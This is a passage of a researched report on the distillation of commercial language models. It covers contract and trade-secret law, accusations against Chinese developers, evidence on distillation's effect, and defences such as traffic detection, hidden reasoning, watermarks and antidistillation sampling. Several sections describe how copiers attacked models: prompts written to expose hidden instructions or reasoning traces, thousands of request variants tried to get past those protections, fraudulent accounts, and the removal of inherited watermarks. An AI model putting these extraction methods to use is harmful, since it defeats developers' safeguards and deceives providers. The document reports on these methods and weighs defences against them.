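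Compulife's case is only partly comparable to distillation. Its database existed before anyone requested a quote, and the competitors rebuilt a large part of it. A language model has no stored table of answers to rebuild, and a few hundred thousand responses are a tiny fraction of those it could produce. A developer would have a stronger claim if a customer had used deceptive prompts to extract hidden reasoning traces, which the developer does try to keep secret.

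AI companies bring trade-secret cases partly because they have few other intellectual-property rights to rely on, according to lawyers cited in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*. These cases tend to involve former employees. xAI, for example, accused OpenAI of obtaining secrets through people it had hired from xAI. A federal judge dismissed the case in June 2026 because xAI hadn't plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. A developer suing over distillation would need to describe what its rival took at least as specifically as this judge required.

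### Computer-access law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, covers people who use a computer without authorisation or exceed the authorisation they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer searched a licence-plate database in return for money. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't exceeded authorised access, because he was allowed to use the database and the Act doesn't punish people for using such access with a bad motive. By the same reasoning, a customer with a valid account who asks Claude questions for a forbidden purpose has probably broken a contract but not this law.

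A customer can become liable once the company has told it to stop. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a start-up kept collecting data after Facebook had sent it a formal demand to stop and blocked its internet address. The Ninth Circuit held that breaking a website's terms isn't enough for liability, but that the start-up was liable for continuing after the demand. The company also has to show at least $5,000 of loss within a year. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court read "loss" to mean technical harm, such as the cost of investigating an intrusion, so sales lost to a cheaper competitor probably don't count.

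### Objections from competition law

If a powerful supplier forbids its customers to compete with it, a court would weigh the harm to competition against the supplier's reasons. California law voids any contract that restrains someone from a lawful business, but in *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020), the state's Supreme Court held that agreements between businesses must be judged by their effects, unless they concern employment or the sale of a company. Federal antitrust law treats most such restrictions similarly.

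The suppliers can reasonably answer that their customers can still build rival models from human data, from their own models' attempts or from open-weight teachers. If OpenAI couldn't impose the condition, it might charge more for answers or keep its strongest models to itself. The objection is more serious where the ban covers more than models. Under Anthropic's wording, a small software company might have to stop using Claude if Anthropic entered its market.

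The objection would also be stronger if every good teacher model came with the same condition. Companies don't break US antitrust law by independently adopting similar terms, but together those terms could leave a newcomer with nowhere to buy advanced training data. This hasn't happened, mainly because permissively licensed models such as DeepSeek-R1 are available.

### Lawsuits so far

By early December 2026, no developer of a commercial language model appears to have sued anyone for distilling it, and no court appears to have ruled on whether doing so is lawful. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its models. Lichtenberg reported at the time that Anthropic had cut off their known access but hadn't announced a lawsuit. According to Interconnects, American academics and open-model developers worried about the terms for years, until about 2024, but no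 one had taken action against the smaller ones.

OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for doctors, brought one of the closest cases in February 2025. It alleged that a competitor, Pathway Medical, had used someone else's medical credentials to access the tool and then written prompts designed to expose its hidden instructions. The claims included theft of trade secrets, unauthorised computer access and breach of contract. The alleged target was the instructions, not answers for training a student model.

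Developers may have good reasons not to sue. A court could rule that the terms are unenforceable, and they would then no longer deter anyone they deter now. The defendant could demand to see how the developer gathered its own training data. A judgment in California is also of limited use against a company with no assets in the United States.

### Europe and China

European law is more favourable to the contracts in one respect. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice considered Ryanair's ban on commercial use of its flight data. It held that if EU database law doesn't protect a database, that law doesn't stop the owner from restricting its use by contract. National contract law still applies, which for Anthropic's European customers means Irish law. The EU's Data Act contains a similar ban. It lets people obtain the data their connected devices produce, but they can't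 use it to develop a competing device.

The EU's trade-secrets directive allows people to reverse engineer a product they lawfully possess, unless they have a valid legal duty not to. A customer who has agreed not to reverse engineer a product may therefore have less protection in Europe than in the United States, where the federal statute has no such exception.

The Beijing Internet Court ruled in 2023 that a person who had made an image with Stable Diffusion owned the copyright because of their choice of prompts and settings. The court did not treat the model's designers as authors. If other courts applied the same reasoning to text, the customer would be more likely than the model's developer to own an answer. China's revised law on unfair competition, in force since October 2025, forbids businesses to obtain another company's data by fraud or by getting around technical protections. Chinese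 officials have defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, according to AsiaOne.

### Authorised ways to distil

Some providers sell distillation as a service. In October 2024 OpenAI introduced tools for storing a large model's answers and using them to tune a smaller OpenAI model, which the second exception in the May 2025 agreement allows. Amazon followed in December with a service on its Bedrock platform for distilling larger models into smaller ones from the same family, including Claude and Llama models. The customer gets a cheaper model for a particular job but has to keep renting it and doesn't own its weights.

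A developer can also negotiate permission. Anthropic's ban exempts uses the company expressly approves, so a large customer could ask to train a specified model for a specified purpose. Ideally, the agreement would define which products count as competing and let the customer keep using the student model after the contract ends.

The simplest option for most developers is to use an open-weight teacher model with a permissive licence. They should still check what the teacher was trained on. If its developer broke a contract with OpenAI to train it, people who later use the model could be affected by a dispute that leads the developer to withdraw it, even though they made no promise to OpenAI themselves.

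### Published chats, an internal classifier and false names

A university researcher who trains a model on ChatGPT conversations that users have posted online has probably not broken any agreement with OpenAI, and ChatGPT's answers are probably not protected by copyright. The users' prompts may be, because people wrote them, and they may also contain personal details. Non-commercial research has a better claim to fair use than a product does, but privacy law could still apply, even if the researcher removes names. If the researcher instead generates new answers through an account, OpenAI's terms do apply. The Alpaca team was in this position when it limited its model to academic use. The terms have no general exception for research, so whether they permit the training depends on whether the finished model competes with OpenAI.

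A narrow classifier for internal use is the easiest case. Say an insurer uses a closed model to sort 50,000 letters into ten categories, then trains a small model on the results to sort the rest. OpenAI's exception covers this as long as the insurer doesn't distribute the classifier or sell access to it. Even if it does, the ban applies only if the classifier competes with OpenAI's products. Anthropic allows tools that categorise content and doesn't require the customer to keep them in-house. Google's general terms forbid training any model on the output, so an insurer using Gemini should use the developer service.

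The exception for classifiers does not extend to using one to train a rival assistant. A reward model trained on GPT-4's verdicts, like those in UltraFeedback, resembles a classifier because it sorts answers into better and worse, and its developer might never share it. But a developer who uses it to train a rival assistant has indirectly used OpenAI's output to develop a competing model.

A rival that uses accounts opened under false names to build an assistant has almost no defence under the developers' contracts. OpenAI requires accurate registration details and bans trading in the keys that give access to its business service, and Google bans hiding one's identity to break its terms. Using false names also exposes the rival to claims it wouldn't face if it had broken the terms under its real name. The deception may be fraud, which would weaken any cap on damages, and misrepresentation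 is an improper means of getting a trade secret, if the developer can show that there was one. If the developer has already banned the rival and told it to stop, each new account also looks more like unauthorised access.

LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ, a company that analysed data from public LinkedIn profiles, suggests what such a case might achieve. hiQ persuaded the Ninth Circuit that collecting public data probably wasn't hacking, but a lower court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, in part through contractors who used fake accounts. The case ended in 2022 with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban on scraping LinkedIn. An AI developer could ask for a similar order against a rival within reach of US courts, but no order could retrieve every copy of the student model's weights if the rival had already released them.

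## How much do rival developers copy, and can it be stopped?

Several American developers say that rivals already train on their models' answers on a large scale, often through accounts opened under false names. Anthropic, which has published the most detailed figures, reported in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had exchanged more than 16 million prompts and answers with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September it was accusing seven companies, and its count for Alibaba alone was more than nine times the February total.

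### The accusations

Anthropic accused Alibaba in a letter to two US senators dated 10 June. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), a Reuters report, Anthropic wrote that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Larger figures appear in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September:

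| Company and its models | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Not accused | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No new figure | |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai (GLM) | Not accused | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
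| Xiaomi (MiMo) | Not accused | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Anthropic says the seventh company, SenseTime, paid data vendors for transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. The June and September counts for Alibaba cover overlapping dates, so adding them would count some exchanges twice.

Many of these exchanges probably never became training examples. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as their own models' work. It also says Moonshot saved at least some of them for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. Zhipu and Xiaomi also had Claude judge answers.

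Anthropic traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, account details that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of MiniMax's product plans. Anthropic holds the records, so outsiders have to take most of this on trust. It also has a commercial interest in the matter, though naming seven companies without good evidence would carry considerable legal risk.

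OpenAI has complained of the same practice since early 2025, when it accused DeepSeek of extracting hidden reasoning traces, according to Interconnects. Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* adds that OpenAI has since reported Chinese attempts to use ChatGPT to recreate a whole training pipeline. Google's threat researchers reported in February 2026 that one campaign had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to draw out its reasoning.

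The US government supports the closed-model developers. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They state that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since late 2024.

At least one part of the advisory is unreliable. The agencies say DeepSeek took data for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025 from models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out in January. DeepSeek updated both of its models during 2025, which may explain part of the mismatch, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the period the agencies give.

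### The replies and the dispute over Kimi K3

Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June. Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that it did not reply to a Chinese state newspaper either. They quote Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said the whole industry uses distillation.

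The most disputed accusation is that Moonshot covertly distilled Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made it on 22 July (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). China rejected the claim and said its AI companies had made their progress independently (The News International, 2026, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*). *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers outside the company also pointed to a lack of evidence.

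According to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, joked in reply that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have set a Guinness record by training a frontier model in 15 days. His date for Fable is questionable, because Reuters reported that Anthropic switched Fable off worldwide in June, after the US Commerce Department restricted it on the 12th. Some customers must therefore have had it before then.

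In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert still thinks the timing makes it unlikely that Fable had any effect on K3. In its September account of Moonshot's campaign, Anthropic also describes requests that went mostly to its Opus models. But the three agencies say Moonshot took a significant amount of Fable data for K3. The public evidence that Moonshot collected Claude's answers is much stronger than the evidence that Fable's answers produced K3.

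### The Reuters review

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents rather than relying on the American companies' claims. The review, which AsiaOne published in November 2026, found that distillation of American models had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use. Companies have built software to automate it, and specialist workers prepare the material.

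Some of the work is small-scale and done quite openly. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University said they chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and trained a Qwen model on the resulting 10,750 examples. Alibaba researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to make training material in languages other than Chinese. In February 2026, a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan said they had GPT-4o write plans for groups of AI agents, then trained a smaller model to make such plans.

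A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because developers can get repeated use out of one expensive query. The Chinese government encourages it because it makes AI cheaper for manufacturers, but the documents contain no instruction for companies to use American models. The review is good evidence that the practice is common in China, but weaker evidence about the leading Chinese models, because a published paper on 10,750 examples reveals little about what went into Qwen or Kimi.

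Developers elsewhere also train models on other models' answers. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) cites Alpaca and Vicuna as examples, and Tülu 3 was also trained largely on such answers. Beren, a blogger who works at the AI company Zyphra, says the company distils from other models too, because it is far cheaper than hiring human experts.

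Fudan's article also mentions that the American company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and didn't say so until developers noticed. This is a weaker comparison, because Moonshot had released K2.5's weights for others to use. The Chinese campaigns use the same training method but differ in their size and their use of false accounts.

### How much text 16 million exchanges could yield

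In February, Lambert estimated that the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns could have produced 150 to 400 billion tokens of text, and said this much could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. Together the campaigns made about 16.4 million exchanges, which would total 164 billion tokens at 10,000 tokens each, or 410 billion at 25,000. By comparison, Olmo 3's developers used about 20 billion tokens for fine-tuning.

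By the same arithmetic, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens. That is almost certainly far more than Alibaba could train on. An agent usually sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, so the total may count the same text many times. Lambert's figures for the length of an exchange are also a guess.

The estimate is useful even if it is inaccurate. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distilling DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller model requires about 4 billion tokens of text. If just 1% of Alibaba's exchanges each produced 10,000 tokens of usable text, Alibaba would have had 15 billion tokens, more than three times that amount.

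Most of the accused companies probably collected enough to matter. Lambert called DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, which was reasonable in February, but that judgement doesn't apply to 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks.

### The case that distillation explains the narrowed gap

A US official who knew about talks with China in July told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. The three security agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Anthropic makes the slightly milder claim that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on extraction.

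The agencies infer distillation's importance mainly from the scale of the campaigns, which is weak evidence. The scale shows that the companies thought Claude's answers were worth having, but they could think so even if the answers supplied only a tenth of their progress. More relevantly, Anthropic says it found in its own experiments that distillation can bring large gains in coding, reasoning and agent work from fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but it gives no figures.

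Wildeford and Bearman argue that distillation matters even if it transfers only part of a model's ability. A copied programming agent can write training data and software for the next model, so the benefit may compound. They also warn that Americans could overestimate what China can do on its own, as they overestimated the number of Soviet missiles in the Cold War. But they acknowledge that the size of the effect is unclear and disputed, and that Chinese companies make advances of their own.

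The best circumstantial evidence that copying has a large effect comes from Zhipu. Anthropic says that before releasing GLM 5.3, Zhipu ran a campaign to copy the hacking skills of leading American models from their answers. According to the House committees, an American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Zhipu may have done other work on hacking in those months, so the timing doesn't prove that copying produced the model's skill.

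Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation might let a developer reach a given level of broad ability with several times less computation, but probably not ten times less. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computation in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If distillation cut the computation a developer needed by a factor of five, a rival with ten times as much computation would still be ahead by a factor of two.

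Epoch AI calls its evidence patchy. Some of that evidence comes from Olmo 3, which beat comparable open models after training on a sixth as many tokens, although distillation was only one part of its training. Epoch AI also compares OpenAI's "mini" models with their larger counterparts. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But OpenAI could train the small model on anything the large one produced, including its hidden reasoning and word probabilities.

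### Why a model has to practise on its own answers

Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Lambert and Beren agree, and both base their argument on reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning changes how often a model does things it already sometimes does, so the model needs to learn from its own attempts, which a developer can't buy from Anthropic.

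Copied answers are useful before this stage. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and the developer samples 64 attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 6%. The rest of the time, every attempt gets the same failing mark and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the developer first fine-tunes the model on a teacher's traces and raises its chance per attempt to 5%, the chance of at least one success is 96%, and the model can then improve without the teacher.

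Beren calls this a cold start and says developers can manage without it. They can sample many attempts, keep the best and fine-tune on those. DeepSeek trained a version of R1 from a raw text predictor by reinforcement learning alone, although that was less efficient and the result was a little odd. In Beren's experience, the harder problems are building varied practice tasks that a model can't cheat on and marking the results reliably.

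This argument has two weaknesses. First, copying can work better than reinforcement learning for a small model, as it did for DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight model trained on R1's answers. Second, a closed model can help with reinforcement learning in ways other than supplying answers. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to help build practice environments, and Zhipu had it write tasks, solutions and tests. If building good tasks is the hard part, as Beren thinks, a developer might benefit more from this help than from copying the model's answers.

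Interconnected, a blog unrelated to Lambert's Interconnects, argues that cutting off access to American models' answers would set independent Chinese developers back only temporarily. It says they distil because China has few good firms that sell expert training data, and that such firms would appear if the supply of answers stopped. The blog also reasoned that companies such as Alibaba had less need to copy because they have plenty of their own data, and noted that Anthropic hadn't caught any of them. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba, which weakens that part of the argument but not the prediction about a cut-off.

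Distillation has probably helped Chinese developers catch up faster, especially in programming and agent work, where they collected the most data, but the public evidence doesn't support calling it the main reason for their progress. Epoch AI suggests a simpler explanation, that the gap has stayed fairly steady because the difference in computing power has too.

### Evidence that would settle the argument

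A developer could measure how much the American answers improved its own model by training it twice, once with them and once without. No accused company has an incentive to publish the result. Anthropic could run a similar test by training an open-weight model on its own models' answers. If it published how much the open-weight model improved after 100,000, a million and ten million exchanges, readers could better estimate how much a campaign of a given size helped.

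Interruptions in access could provide another test. If answers from American models drive Chinese progress, new Chinese models should improve noticeably more slowly in the months after a successful block. The slowdown should be small or brief if Beren and Interconnected are right. Anthropic's account suggests there hasn't yet been a successful block, which the test would need.

The two views also predict different patterns across skills. Copying should produce sudden gains in the subjects a company collected answers on, soon after an American model became good at them, while better engineering or algorithms should produce gains across many subjects, including some that nobody targeted. Epoch AI warns that distilled models may do better on well-known benchmarks than in general, so tests that no developer has seen would help distinguish the two explanations.

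### Spotting copiers in traffic

Most defences begin by looking for suspicious patterns of use. A single request for a careful data analysis is innocent, but Anthropic becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at one narrow skill. In DeepSeek's case, the accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. Anthropic has trained classifiers to recognise such patterns, and it can require a customer it suspects to prove their identity. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about suspected copying through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

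Developers have had some success in detecting and deterring copying, but a defence at one company can push copying towards another. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Zhipu gave up on copying Fable's hacking skills because of Fable's stronger safeguards, but then switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model.

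The companies mostly reach Claude through resellers that spread requests over thousands of accounts with false identities, so banning accounts achieves little. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts it had linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to others. Companies can also buy saved conversations, which account bans can't prevent. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) identifies this practice as harder to stop than direct access through accounts.

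Measures against copying also burden honest customers. A university team that tests Claude on 50,000 similar questions produces traffic much like that of a rival developer copying the model. Identity checks deter people with good reasons for privacy, such as journalists in authoritarian countries.

Even an accurate detector will mostly flag innocent accounts if copying is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 accounts belong to copiers, and a detector catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It will flag 95 copiers' accounts and 999 innocent ones.

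### Hiding the reasoning

Hiding a model's reasoning deprives copiers of the most useful text. Lambert thinks Google probably stopped showing Gemini's full reasoning traces because it feared distillation, even though outside researchers had built early work on them. Claude returns a summary of its reasoning. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also introduced "preserved thinking", which stops new customers of its developer service from changing the instructions, tools or messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a long conversation. Copiers had used such changes to make Claude reveal its reasoning.

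Some companies still recovered hidden reasoning. Anthropic describes one that tried more than 12,000 different requests, most of which failed, and then used the successful ones on a larger scale.

These defences also hurt people who aren't copying the model. If Claude gives a bookkeeper the wrong tax figure, a summary of its reasoning may not show whether it misread an invoice or used an old tax rate. Preserved thinking may make it harder for developers to save money by shortening earlier messages. Researchers lose a way to study how the strongest models reach their answers.

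### Watermarks that survive in a student

A watermark doesn't prevent copying, but it may provide evidence of it. In a common design, a secret key and the preceding words divide the vocabulary in half at each step, into "green" and "red" tokens. The model then slightly favours green ones. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens. If a text has T tokens and g of them are green, the test statistic is

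$$z=\frac{g-T/2}{\sqrt{T}/2}$$

Ordinary text should score close to zero. A 1,000-token answer with 600 green tokens scores 6.3, which would happen by chance less than once in a billion times.

A student trained on watermarked answers also favours green tokens, but less strongly. Suppose it chooses them 51% of the time. That preference would be undetectable in 1,000 tokens, but in 100,000 tokens the expected number of green ones is 51,000, and the score is again 6.3. An investigator who can question the student at length can therefore detect even a very weak preference.

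In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Tom Sander and colleagues used a student model's weights to detect that it had been trained on watermarked text. The chance of a false alarm was less than 1 in 100,000, even when only 5% of the fine-tuning text carried the watermark. The method suits open-weight models such as Qwen and Kimi. However, Leyi Pan and colleagues showed in 2025 that a determined copier can remove the inherited watermark without losing much of what the student has learned.

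Watermarks have little effect on ordinary users. Google tested one on nearly 20 million Gemini answers and found no meaningful difference in users' ratings. Watermarks work less well where only one next token is correct, as in much code, because the model has no equally good alternative. A positive test also wouldn't prove that a company had queried the teacher, since the company could have collected watermarked answers from the public web.

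### Answers altered to teach less

A service can also change its answers so that they remain useful to read but are bad to train on. Yash Savani and colleagues proposed antidistillation sampling in 2025. The teacher's developer takes a stand-in for the unknown student, with weights θ, and a set of test problems on which the stand-in has loss ℓ. Training the stand-in on token k moves its weights in the direction that makes k more probable. To a first approximation, this changes its loss on the test problems in proportion to

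$$\Delta_k=\nabla_\theta \ell\cdot\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(k)$$

If Δ_k is positive, training on that token makes the stand-in worse at the test problems. The teacher, which would normally choose token k with probability p_k, chooses it instead with a probability proportional to

$$p_k\,e^{\lambda\Delta_k}$$

where λ sets the strength of the change. Suppose two tokens are equally likely and λΔ is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. The teacher will now choose the first 73% of the time.

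Calculating Δ_k separately for every possible token would be far too slow, so the method makes a second copy of the stand-in and adjusts it slightly in the direction that increases its loss. If this worsened copy gives a token a higher probability than the original does, that token is bad training data. The service then only needs to run two small models alongside the teacher.

In tests on mathematics problems, students trained on the altered traces did much worse than students trained on ordinary traces of similar accuracy. The stronger the change, the more the teacher's own accuracy fell. DOGe, a related method from 2025, retrains the teacher's last layer to have the same effect, so the service doesn't have to run extra models for every answer.

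These experiments used small models, and the students trained on whatever they received. A large developer would test a sample first, and the three US agencies say Chinese companies already check answer quality to detect such countermeasures. The method also depends on how closely the stand-in resembles the real student.

The agencies nonetheless recommend subtly altering answers to suspected copiers. This is the most worrying defence for honest customers, because they may never find out that their answers are slightly worse, whereas a customer whose account Anthropic has wrongly banned can complain. In the earlier example, ten times as many honest customers as copiers would receive altered answers. Companies could reduce the harm by altering only the reasoning, not the final answer, or by having a person review the account before altering anything.

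### What governments have done

On 23 April 2026 Kratsios issued a White House memorandum on "adversarial distillation", accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns against American models. He called for the government and companies to share information and defences, and promised to explore ways of holding the culprits accountable. According to Fudan's article, Kratsios acknowledged that legitimate distillation is an essential part of AI development. The State Department told its diplomats to raise the issue with other governments.

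In July, Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu and warned that some of the conduct could amount to intellectual property theft. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side made no concrete commitments. China has since hardened its public position, and Martindale reports that by September it was warning of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

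Congress has been slow to act. In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would create a public list of companies that carry out distillation attacks and lead to sanctions against them. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the bill, and it does not appear to have become law by early December. A bipartisan bill from October would have the standards agency NIST write guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). On 20 November the two House committees recommended penalising companies that extract capabilities illicitly.

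Wildeford and Bearman want the Commerce Department to put the companies on the Entity List. American suppliers would then need a licence to export to them, and such licences are usually refused. They also propose sanctions under a 2022 law against trade-secret theft, though they admit that treating a model's abilities as a trade secret would be a new interpretation. Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by October the government had put no company on the list for distillation. In June, Reuters found that the Commerce Department had held off listing DeepSeek to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

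Zhipu is already on the Entity List, yet Anthropic still attributes 3.4 million exchanges to it, which suggests that listing a company wouldn't be enough to stop copying. Lambert argues that limiting chip sales would have far more effect than trying to stop distillation, which seems almost impossible to prevent while companies sell access to their models. Anthropic also favours chip controls, because a company needs advanced chips to train on the answers it collects.

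### The risk to lawful research

A broad law against distillation could catch ordinary research. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何映辰, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes experts' objections to the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The main one is that the bill relies too heavily on whether someone has broken a company's terms of service. Those terms differ between companies, and courts might not enforce them. A company can also change its terms at any time, which could in effect widen a federal offence.

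The experts would limit the law to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction of a model's abilities. That would cover the campaigns Anthropic describes, but not a student who trains a small model on a few thousand answers bought under their own name. They also want explicit protection for open-source development and safety research, and a public summary of the evidence against any company the government names. The summary would address a weakness in the current accusations, since the claim that Moonshot built K3 from Fable has never come with evidence outsiders could check.
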